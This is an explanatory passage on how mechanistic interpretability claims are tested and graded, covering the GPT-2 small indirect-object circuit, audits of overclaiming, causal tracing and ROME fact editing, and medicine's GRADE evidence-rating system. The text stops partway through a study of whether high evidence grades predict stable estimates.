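# Grading schemes and reporting standards for mechanistic interpretability claims

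## What do mechanistic interpretability claims say, and how are they tested?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. Developers design how a network learns, but they do not write the procedure it ends up following, so researchers have to recover that procedure from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

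Mechanistic interpretability has no agreed rules for testing claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other about the mechanism behind one behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that their experiments were too different to compare. Since 2025, several research groups have proposed remedies, such as scales for grading how well the evidence supports a claim and lists of what a paper must disclose. Most of these proposals date from 2026 and remain untested. Readers need to know what interpretability researchers claim and where their numbers come from to evaluate these proposals.

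### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. This running total is called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input, whereas its parameters stay the same across inputs.

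Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An attention head carries information between tokens by giving each token so far a weight and bringing over a weighted mixture of their information. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's numbers separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can separate out one head's contribution because the residual stream is a sum. They can then remove or swap that contribution and let the rest of the computation proceed.

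The best-known worked example concerns GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by present standards, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

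### Four kinds of claim

The weakest claim is that a property can be read from a model's activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI sentences and trained a probe to predict task failure from the 768 values of the residual stream at layer 8. The probe scored 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contain information about failure, but a probe alone can't show whether later layers use it.

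Bolder claims link a concept to a direction in the activations. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations using only a few of many thousands of "features" at a time, and label each feature by the text that activates it. In the same experiment, one feature out of 24,576, automatically labeled "cryptographic keys", stood out on failed trials. It was active on the 45 sentences in which someone hands over "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of those and on 7.5% of the rest. If the model failed because it treated door keys as encryption keys and lost track of the names, removing the feature's contribution should have raised accuracy. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed it, accuracy on the 45 sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature therefore predicts failure but does not explain it, at least at that layer.

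Testing a claim that a component matters requires an intervention. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or its value on another input. In activation patching, they record a component's activity on one chosen input, insert it into the run on another, and measure how the output changes. Wang and colleagues replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the final logits with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. Three pushed the output towards the correct name, and two pushed it away.

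The most ambitious claim is that a particular set of components carries out the task. Such a set is a circuit.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from those few heads, at each stage looking for earlier heads that fed the ones they had already found. They ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups, and a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

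| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the subject's name to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", register that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Register the same thing by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
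| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

Each role is supported by separate experiments, which vary in strength. The researchers checked whether the name movers copy names in general. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also listed further checks for the duplicate token and induction heads but did not run them for lack of time.

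To test the whole set of heads, the researchers ran it alone, with every other head switched off. Setting the other heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's usual output. Instead, they fixed each excluded head at its average output over sentences from the same template with three different names. Those averages preserve the grammar but lose the repeated name, which the task depends on. The MLPs stayed on. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied this technique, called mean ablation, to models with three to four billion parameters, and compared each set of removed heads with random sets from the same layers.

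### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Write F for the average logit difference, M for the whole model and C for the circuit run alone. Faithfulness asks for a small gap between the two:

|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

Since 0.46 is 13% of 3.56, Wang and colleagues could report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

They did not think this was enough. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits side by side, either of which can do the task. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful, and an account that named only that one would miss half the mechanism. So they added completeness: circuit and model should still agree after the researcher removes the same heads from both. For a set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

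|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every possible K. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small scores. A greedy search, which built up K head by head so as to make the disagreement large, found sets that scored as high as 3.09. That is 87% of 3.56. By coincidence the same percentage measures both the performance the circuit keeps and the worst disagreement with the model that anyone found.

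Minimality guards against padding. For each head v there must be some set K such that removing v on top of K changes the circuit's score:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Head 7.9 (layer 7, head 9, counting from zero), one of the S-inhibition heads, passes easily. Removing it after the other three heads in its group lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.24. Some backup heads barely pass, with a change of 0.04, about 1% of the model's score.

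The researchers also tested a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than that of the full 26-head circuit. But when they knocked out whole groups of heads, the model could still do the task and the smaller circuit could not. Under the greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly. The 26-head circuit is therefore better than the 13-head one but still incomplete.

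### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Much of the later literature uses a different vocabulary, for which Barez and colleagues give formulas. The necessity of a set of components is the share of performance that disappears when researchers ablate the set:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the set ÷ normal performance)

Sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything else:

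sufficiency = performance with only the set ÷ normal performance

By this definition, the well-known 87% is a sufficiency score, 3.10 divided by 3.56. Specificity compares how much an ablation damages the target behaviour with how much it damages a list of behaviours that includes the target and some controls. It equals 1 if the ablation damages only the target. Papers use some terms differently. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" to mean how much of a behaviour the identified parts account for, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues called "faithfulness".

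In GPT-2 small, these properties do not always occur together. The name movers write the answer, yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Their necessity score is therefore 0.05. Removing the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the wrong name gets the higher logit and the layer's necessity score is above 1. But the layer cannot do the task alone, because an MLP moves nothing from one token to another. The researchers did not compute a specificity score, but they found that two of the induction heads are among the most active in the model at continuing repeated strings of random tokens, so removing them would probably damage a good deal besides IOI.

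### Grades, reporting standards and benchmarks

A paper may report any of these scores, but the formulas don't determine which ones it must report or how strong a claim they support. Reporting standards address the first question and grading schemes address the second, though discussions of rigour often conflate the two.

An evidence grade labels how well supported a claim is, using stated criteria. Lan and colleagues point to GRADE, which clinicians and methodologists built to rate the certainty of medical evidence. A reporting standard lists what a paper must state, whatever its results. Lan and colleagues' example is MIAME, which sets the minimum that biologists must report about a microarray experiment (a measurement of many genes' activity at once) so that others can interpret and repeat it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a reporting standard for interpretability that would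 have authors say whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that singles out the causal explanation, list its assumptions, stress-test at least one of them, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing methods, such as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which scores techniques for finding circuits.

In the IOI case, a grade would apply to the claim that "these 26 heads identify the indirect object in GPT-2 small". A reporting standard would require the researchers to describe their templates, their three-name averages and the MLPs they left running, all of which they described. A benchmark would score the technique they used to find the heads on other tasks. A claim can deserve a low grade even when the paper discloses everything, and a technique with an excellent benchmark score can still produce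 a false claim about another model. Some proposals combine these approaches. Barez and colleagues offer metrics for judging methods and a protocol that asks researchers to report the results on every metric, favourable or not, but they don't assign grades.

### What 87% faithfulness allows a reader to conclude

Strictly, the finding is only that 26 heads of GPT-2 small produce an average logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's 3.56, on sentences from 15 templates, with the MLPs running and the other heads fixed at their average outputs on sentences with three different names. The percentage changes if researchers switch the other heads off in a different way.

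The measure behind the 87% figure can exceed 100%, and above that point a higher score means the circuit matches the model less closely. The figure therefore does not mean that 87% of the mechanism is explained. In the minimality tests, removing both negative name movers raised the circuit's score to 4.07, above the whole model's. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads with a similar opposing effect in a much larger model, and removing them nearly tripled the margin between the right label and the wrong one. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested an automatically pruned IOI circuit that scored 149% on their version of the measure.

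The 87% figure compares averages, which can be close even when individual answers differ. Zhang and colleagues looked at the individual answers. They reran the 26-head circuit with mean ablation and found a faithfulness of 0.956, using a formula that first subtracts an empty circuit's score. The circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but made the same mistake on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The model makes only 884 errors in 100,000 sentences, so they hardly affect the average.

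When the researchers restored other heads at 63 positions, most of the missing errors returned, raising the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on a separate test set. Some of the information those heads contributed was about the object. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with information from the same sentence about a "snack", the right name again scored higher on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. The object therefore affects which name scores higher, although the find-and-discard procedure doesn't include it. The 93.3% failure rate on "the keys" is consistent with this effect.

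The figure also depends only on which heads are in the circuit, so swapping the roles in the table at random would leave F(C) at 3.10. The roles need separate evidence, and Wang and colleagues offered some. If the model works by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should mislead it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John". They conceded that a person could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

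Finally, a high score does not show that the circuit is the only candidate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablating a circuit supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but does not yet establish a unique location for the behaviour. A reader who had only the faithfulness scores would have chosen the 13-head circuit.

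## How often do the claims go further than the evidence?

Two audits from 2026 tried to count how often authors word a result more strongly than their experiment allows. Both found strong wording to be common, but the counts depend heavily on who did the coding and what the coders read.

### Comparing the verb with the method

The larger audit is a pilot study that Joshi and colleagues attached to their position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They took 186 claims from 50 papers dating from 2021 to 2026 and placed each claim twice on a three-rung ladder of causal evidence. On rung 1, two things go together. On rung 2, changing one changes the other. Rung 3 concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The method rung is the highest that the experiment can reach, and the claim rung is the one that the wording implies:

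gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

Training a probe is a rung 1 method, while ablation and activation patching are rung 2 methods. Joshi and colleagues' codebook assigns the wording of claims to rungs too. It puts "correlates with" and "is decodable from" on rung 1, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" on rung 2, and "encodes", "represents", "stores", "computes" and "the circuit" on rung 3. An author who trains a probe and then writes that the model "encodes" sentiment is therefore making a rung 3 claim from rung 1 evidence, a gap of two.

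Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) went further than their evidence. The gap was one rung for 76 of them, typically because a patching result was described as a mechanism, and two rungs for the other 23. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate (64%) and papers on applied or production systems the lowest (35%). Claims in abstracts had a gap about as often as claims elsewhere (53.3% and 52.9%), although authors often blame strong wording on the word limit of an abstract.

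Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite these gaps between claims and evidence as a reason to distrust the findings. They think the field has not yet settled on words for different strengths of causal evidence, and that many authors write "encodes" when they mean only "can be decoded from". Similarly, authors who write "the circuit" may just mean the one they found, without claiming it is the only one. One paper with gaps described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated its results.

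### How much the figure depends on the annotator

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and scored them. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. In that check, 84% of the claims needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then scored all 186 claims using the same fixed prompt.

Joshi and colleagues measured agreement among the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method rung and 0.56 for the claim rung. Only the method rung met the threshold of 0.6 that they had set before looking at the data. All seven models gave the same claim rung to only 34.4% of the claims.

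The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% when DeepSeek V3 scored them to 66% when Mistral Large did. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 53.5% of claims in the original session, where it could look up papers and people oversaw it, but in only 41.9% with the fixed prompt. The published confidence interval of 44% to 63% covers uncertainty from the sampling of papers but not from the choice of annotator, which changes the result more. Agreement between models is weak evidence that the scores are right, because they were all trained on much the same interpretability papers and could share the same misreadings.

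The rate also depends on the coding rules. Joshi and colleagues put a cautious "may encode" on the same rung as a flat "encodes" because they wanted to capture what a hurried reader or a policy-maker could take away. That is reasonable, but it measures the risk of misreading rather than overclaiming by authors. When they reclassified the 12 claims whose gap rested only on a "the" or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%.

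The rule for "encodes" is the most contestable. The codebook places the word on rung 3, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors, at the end of the same appendix, gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only evidence of association. Under the checklist, the author with the sentiment probe has no gap between claim and evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the word in two senses themselves, so it is hard to blame other authors for doing the same.

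The method can also miss overclaiming, so the 86 claims without a gap are not necessarily sound. For example, if an author patches a component on sentences from one template and writes that it "mediates" the behaviour, the claim has a gap of zero, even if the author goes on to write about language models in general.

### Scores in place of assumptions

Lin and Liu suspected that authors report a validation score, such as faithfulness, without stating their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, someone who patches an attention head and sees the output change assumes that the patch did not activate a second pathway that is normally inactive.

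They first picked ten papers by hand from work on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (which matches parts of a network to the variables of a simpler causal model). One coder judged each paper on four dimensions. Two coders later applied the same rubric to 30 papers. Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, on the same scale as alpha.

| Dimension | Ten papers, one coder | Kappa between two coders, 30 papers |
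|---|---|---|
| A. What kind of claim does the abstract make? | Causal with a stated basis: 0; causal without one: 2; implicitly causal: 8; association only: 0 | 0.56 |
| B. Does the main text state identification assumptions? | In a dedicated section: 0; in part: 6; not at all: 4 | 0.26 |
| C. Does the paper test whether the claim could be false? | Yes: 0; sensitivity analysis only: 3; no: 7 | 0.52 |
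| D. Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | Yes: 5; partly: 3; no: 2 | 0.43 |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both written to show how validation scores can mislead.

The coders found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of the 30 papers. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used validation scores as a substitute, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements. The lower count always uses the more lenient label. Even with those labels, all six papers on sparse autoencoders counted as substituting, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to earlier papers on the pitfalls of patching, which may have made researchers in that area more careful.

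### What an abstract cannot show

The coders read only the 30 papers' titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. Abstracts have no sections, so the coders could only have counted zero dedicated sections. Lin and Liu disclose this restriction and say that the counts describe only the most visible layer of a paper, but they still call the absence of dedicated sections their "robust structural finding", which goes further than the evidence. Similarly, the 19 to 26 papers are those whose *abstracts* mention a score but no assumptions, and the main text of any of them may discuss the assumptions at length.

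The ten-paper audit is better evidence on this point because the coder searched the main texts, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. Machine-learning researchers don't customarily set out their identification strategy near the start of a paper, as economists do, so the lack of a dedicated section mostly reflects a difference in custom. Six of the ten papers partly discussed their assumptions. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that they chose the ten papers by hand, so the counts can't be generalized to the field.

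Some of the coding also looks wrong. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but the circuit for indirect object identification has 26. They give the paper a "no" for testing whether its claim could be false, although Wang and colleagues ran a greedy search that was such a test. Lin and Liu also fault the paper for not stating that the circuit exhausts all causal pathways, but that statement would have been false, because the same search had shown that the circuit was incomplete. Lin and Liu have released their evidence for every paper, so others can check the remaining nine.

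Agreement was lowest on dimension B, where the coders disagreed about whether an informal remark about limitations counts as a partial disclosure. Lin and Liu say this supports their case, since a clearly stated assumption would be easy to spot. But a vague rubric would produce the same disagreement. When another coder recoded the 30 records, agreement with the settled labels was close to chance on dimension B (kappa 0.08) and poor on D (0.25).

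*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify papers from three large machine-learning conferences. On average, only 56% of the papers on explaining models claimed to have run any experiment on whether their explanations were faithful, which suggests a more basic gap than unstated assumptions. These papers cover a much wider field than mechanistic interpretability, and the figure doesn't show whether the experiments were done well.

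### Labels that say more than the test

Nouns can overstate a result as easily as verbs, and neither audit scored nouns separately. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a web page that assesses well-known interpretability results, lists "world model", "deception feature" and "knowledge neuron" among the labels that imply more theory than the evidence supports. "World model" comes from work on a network trained on the board game Othello, where researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activations with a linear probe. The page describes the causal evidence in this work as strong, but the term "world model" suggests much more than a board state that a probe can decode.

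Another example is a circuit that completes Python docstrings, the short descriptions programmers attach to their functions. Its discoverers said it performs "variable binding", but according to Mechanistic Validity, the experiments do not distinguish this from copying a word based on its position. Automatic labels can also go further than the evidence, as with the GPT-2 small feature for "cryptographic keys" that responded to door keys.

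"Knowledge neuron" belongs to a line of research on where language models store facts. There, other researchers have tested the strong wording directly.

### Where does a language model keep a fact?

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find the parts of a model that matter when it recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. The third run has the same noise, except that the researchers restore the activations at one token and one layer to their clean values. The indirect effect of those activations is the probability they win back:

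indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and restoration) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

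To test this, they tried to rewrite facts in those MLPs using their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats one of an MLP's weight matrices, W, as a memory in which a key k (the pattern of activity for the subject) retrieves a value v (the information about that subject), so that Wk = v. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris, ROME finds a new value that makes the model answer "Paris", then alters W so that the Space Needle's key retrieves that value while other keys retrieve nearly what they did before.

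ROME worked very well on CounterFact, a collection of false facts that the researchers compiled to test edits. The edited model preferred the new answer on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4% of rewordings. It kept the right answer for similar subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Averaged over many facts, edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, close to the site that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence of an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". In Joshi and colleagues' codebook, "stored" is a rung 3 word, but tracing and editing are both rung 2 methods.

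### Editing works in the wrong places too

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layers where tracing finds that fact, as it should if editing succeeds because it reaches the place where the fact is stored. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, gets right. For many of them, the tracing effect was largest outside the range of layers that researchers usually edit.

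The researchers scored each edit by the fraction of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The second comparison is less damaging than it looks. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failures at that one layer. But near-uniform success is also a problem for the storage claim, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer cannot show that the fact was stored there.

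Hase and colleagues also looked for a connection between tracing results and editing success using other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, which seem more likely to depend on where the fact is. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. It explained the most in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model recover the true answer from a noisy prompt. Even in that task, always picking an MLP in the early to middle layers would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose where to edit.

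Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights will alter the answer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact, which would explain why the exact layer matters so little. But editing can no longer be used to confirm the location that tracing finds. Hase and colleagues cautioned that they had studied only two fairly small models, short English prompts and edits to MLPs.

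### What researchers have found since

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) extends the doubt from facts to truthfulness. It repeats an experiment that used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a seven-billion-parameter model, then shifted those heads' activations to make the model's answers more truthful. With the original kind of edit, the chosen heads clearly beat random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But when Wang and Veitch trained the edits to be as effective as possible, 16 random heads often did just as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to matching the effect of retraining the whole model. The chosen heads had done better in the first comparison because the edits were weak. Wang and Veitch also tried editing 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time. Five of them worked just as well, and the probes had rated none of the five highly.

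For facts, later work has mostly confirmed that causal tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that ROME loses only a little performance without its localisation step. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer in three models and found that a single fixed layer usually does nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, on the WikiBio dataset, accuracy was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best fixed layer, and 0.69 with layer selection by causal tracing.

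Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. This is only a handful of examples, but if the fact were stored in one layer, rephrasing the question should not change the result.

The broader finding has held up better. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two models that fill in masked words in any order rather than writing from left to right. They found the same site, in the early to middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, and two other localisation techniques agreed closely with tracing. Whether that site was also the best to edit depended on the model. The rank correlation between tracing and edit success across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33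 in the other, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

Some evidence points the other way. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) cites work on editing and unlearning (making a model forget something) in which locations chosen by mechanistic analysis far outperform random ones. It offers the explanation that MLPs dominate the circuits for factual knowledge. This is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found, because a random location is a weak baseline. Always editing a middle MLP would probably beat it without any tracing.

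It is also doubtful that ROME changes "facts". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that edited models did much worse when the test reversed the relation or used a synonym, and argues that the edits alter brittle patterns of words more than knowledge. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged part of this in the original ROME paper, noting that ROME needs two separate edits to change both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle".

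## How does medicine grade evidence?

The claim that language models store facts in their middle layers looked well supported in 2022 and much weaker a year later, but interpretability researchers had no agreed scale for recording the change. Medicine has such a scale, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which reviewers use to rate how certain they are about a treatment's effect. According to *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), GRADE's developers built it in the 2000s, after an appraisal of 106 earlier rating systems found none that could distinguish strong evidence from weak. More than 110 professional organisations have endorsed it.

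*Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that two decades of papers had left the GRADE guidance badly organised and partly out of date. Guyatt and other developers therefore condensed it into Core GRADE, a seven-part series in the medical journal *BMJ*.

### From a set of trials to a grade

A GRADE rating applies to a body of evidence about one outcome, not to an individual paper. For the same 15 trials of a drug, reviewers might rate the evidence that it saves lives as moderate and the evidence that it shortens hospital stays as low. *A methodologic survey on use of the GRADE approach in evidence syntheses* found that some reviewers in urology and nephrology misapply the method by rating each study separately.

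Raters start with a precise question that specifies the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. They collect the studies that address it and usually pool the results into one estimate. If the studies are randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, the evidence is initially rated high. If researchers only observed people who did or did not receive the treatment, it is initially rated low, because the two groups may have differed in other ways that statistical adjustment does not fully correct for.

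Raters then look for five kinds of problem, each of which can lower the rating by one level or sometimes two.

| Reason to lower the rating | What raters look for |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in design or conduct that could push results in one direction, such as assessors knowing who had the treatment |
| Inconsistency | Studies that disagree by more than chance would explain |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question |
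| Imprecision | A confidence interval so wide that its two ends support different conclusions |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies never reached print |

Flaws in some trials do not automatically lower the rating of the evidence. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of steroids for pneumonia. Steroids shortened hospital stays by an average of 1.0 day in three trials at low risk of bias and 4.4 days in six weaker trials. The reviewers used only the three better trials, which had most of the patients, and did not lower the rating. If the two sets had agreed, the reviewers would have kept all nine trials and still not lowered the rating, since the flaws would apparently have had little effect on the results.

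Raters can also raise the rating of observational evidence. They may raise it by one level if the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and by two if it is above 5 or below 0.2, because modelling suggests that hidden differences between groups rarely produce effects of that size. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which is enough to raise the rating by one level. Raters may also raise it if the effect grows with the dose, but this pattern can be misleading. Several studies found that the risk of pancreatic cancer rose with coffee consumption, but the cause was smoking, and people who smoked more also drank more coffee.

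Core GRADE includes only those two reasons. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* still lists a third, which lets raters raise the level when any remaining bias would have worked against the effect they see.

Raters assign the evidence one of four levels. High means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate means they think it is probably close but could be substantially different. Low means it may well be substantially different, and very low means it probably is.

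### An example, and a choice hidden in it

*Comparative effectiveness of different core muscle training regimens* reviewed exercise for chronic low back pain. The reviewers pooled 15 trials with 693 participants and found that training reduced pain intensity by 0.56 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 1.08). Because the trials were randomised, the evidence started with a high rating. The reviewers lowered the rating one level for risk of bias, since more than 60% of the studies had problems with blinding, and another for inconsistency, since over 90% of the variation between results exceeded what chance would produce. They found no serious problem under the other three headings, so the final rating was low.

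The rating for imprecision is debatable. The interval for back pain runs from a large benefit to almost none, and whether that matters depends on the exact claim being rated. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tells raters to choose that claim before they consider imprecision. If the claim is that the treatment has some effect, the rating stands, because the interval excludes zero. If the claim is that the effect exceeds the smallest difference patients would consider important, the evidence would lose another level and end at very low, because any plausible threshold for pain lies inside the interval.

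Guyatt and colleagues show the same thing with deaths from pneumonia. Steroids prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. From the same data, raters keep the rating if the smallest reduction they consider important is 5 deaths per 1,000, and lower it if that threshold is 10.

GRADE's developers acknowledge that the rules still require judgement. Guyatt and colleagues report that different review teams call a study high-risk after one, two or three flawed items, and doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page describes good ratings as the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts". But raters have to write down what they judged and why, so a reader can dispute the imprecision rating for back pain without redoing the review.

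### Older alternatives

Attempts to make causal claims in medicine more rigorous predate GRADE. In *The Environment and disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, proposed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. They are the association's strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, whether the cause comes first, whether the effect grows with the dose, whether a causal link is biologically plausible, whether it fits what else is known, whether experiments support it, and whether there are similar cases.

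People now often call these the "Bradford Hill criteria", but Hill called them "viewpoints", and one of his closest colleagues called them an "aid to thought", as Lucas and McMichael note in *Association or causation*. Hill attached no scores to them and left readers to weigh them. A checklist would have been a mistake. The link between smoking and lung cancer, for example, does badly on specificity because smoking causes many diseases. Several of the viewpoints survive in GRADE as reasons to raise or lower a rating.

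*The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence*, from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, ranks evidence mainly by study design. For questions about treatment, it puts systematic reviews of randomised trials at level 1, single trials at level 2, weaker comparisons at levels 3 and 4, and reasoning from mechanisms at level 5. Users may move a study down for poor quality or imprecision and up for a large effect, so the contrast with GRADE is smaller than the table suggests. A practical difference is that the Oxford levels work even when nobody has written a systematic review (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, *Introductory Document*, 2011). That would suit interpretability, where a claim often rests on one paper, but ranking by design does little to distinguish two papers that both used ablation.

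### Do high grades predict anything?

If a grading scheme works, estimates with high grades should be right more often than estimates with low grades. Nobody knows a treatment's true effect, so researchers instead test whether an estimate stays about the same when later trials are added. This is an imperfect substitute, because trials that share a bias can keep agreeing on a wrong estimate.

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, took 50 bodies of evidence from 37 reports by Cochrane, an international publisher of systematic reviews. Each body of evidence had a high grade and more than eight trials. The researchers ordered the trials by publication date and cut the sequences at different points, so that a reviewer might see only the first four or six trials. Thirteen professional reviewers, who did not know the final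 results, graded the resulting 160 dossiers using a slightly adapted form of GRADE, with two reviewers grading each dossier. An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar to the final one in size and statistical significance.

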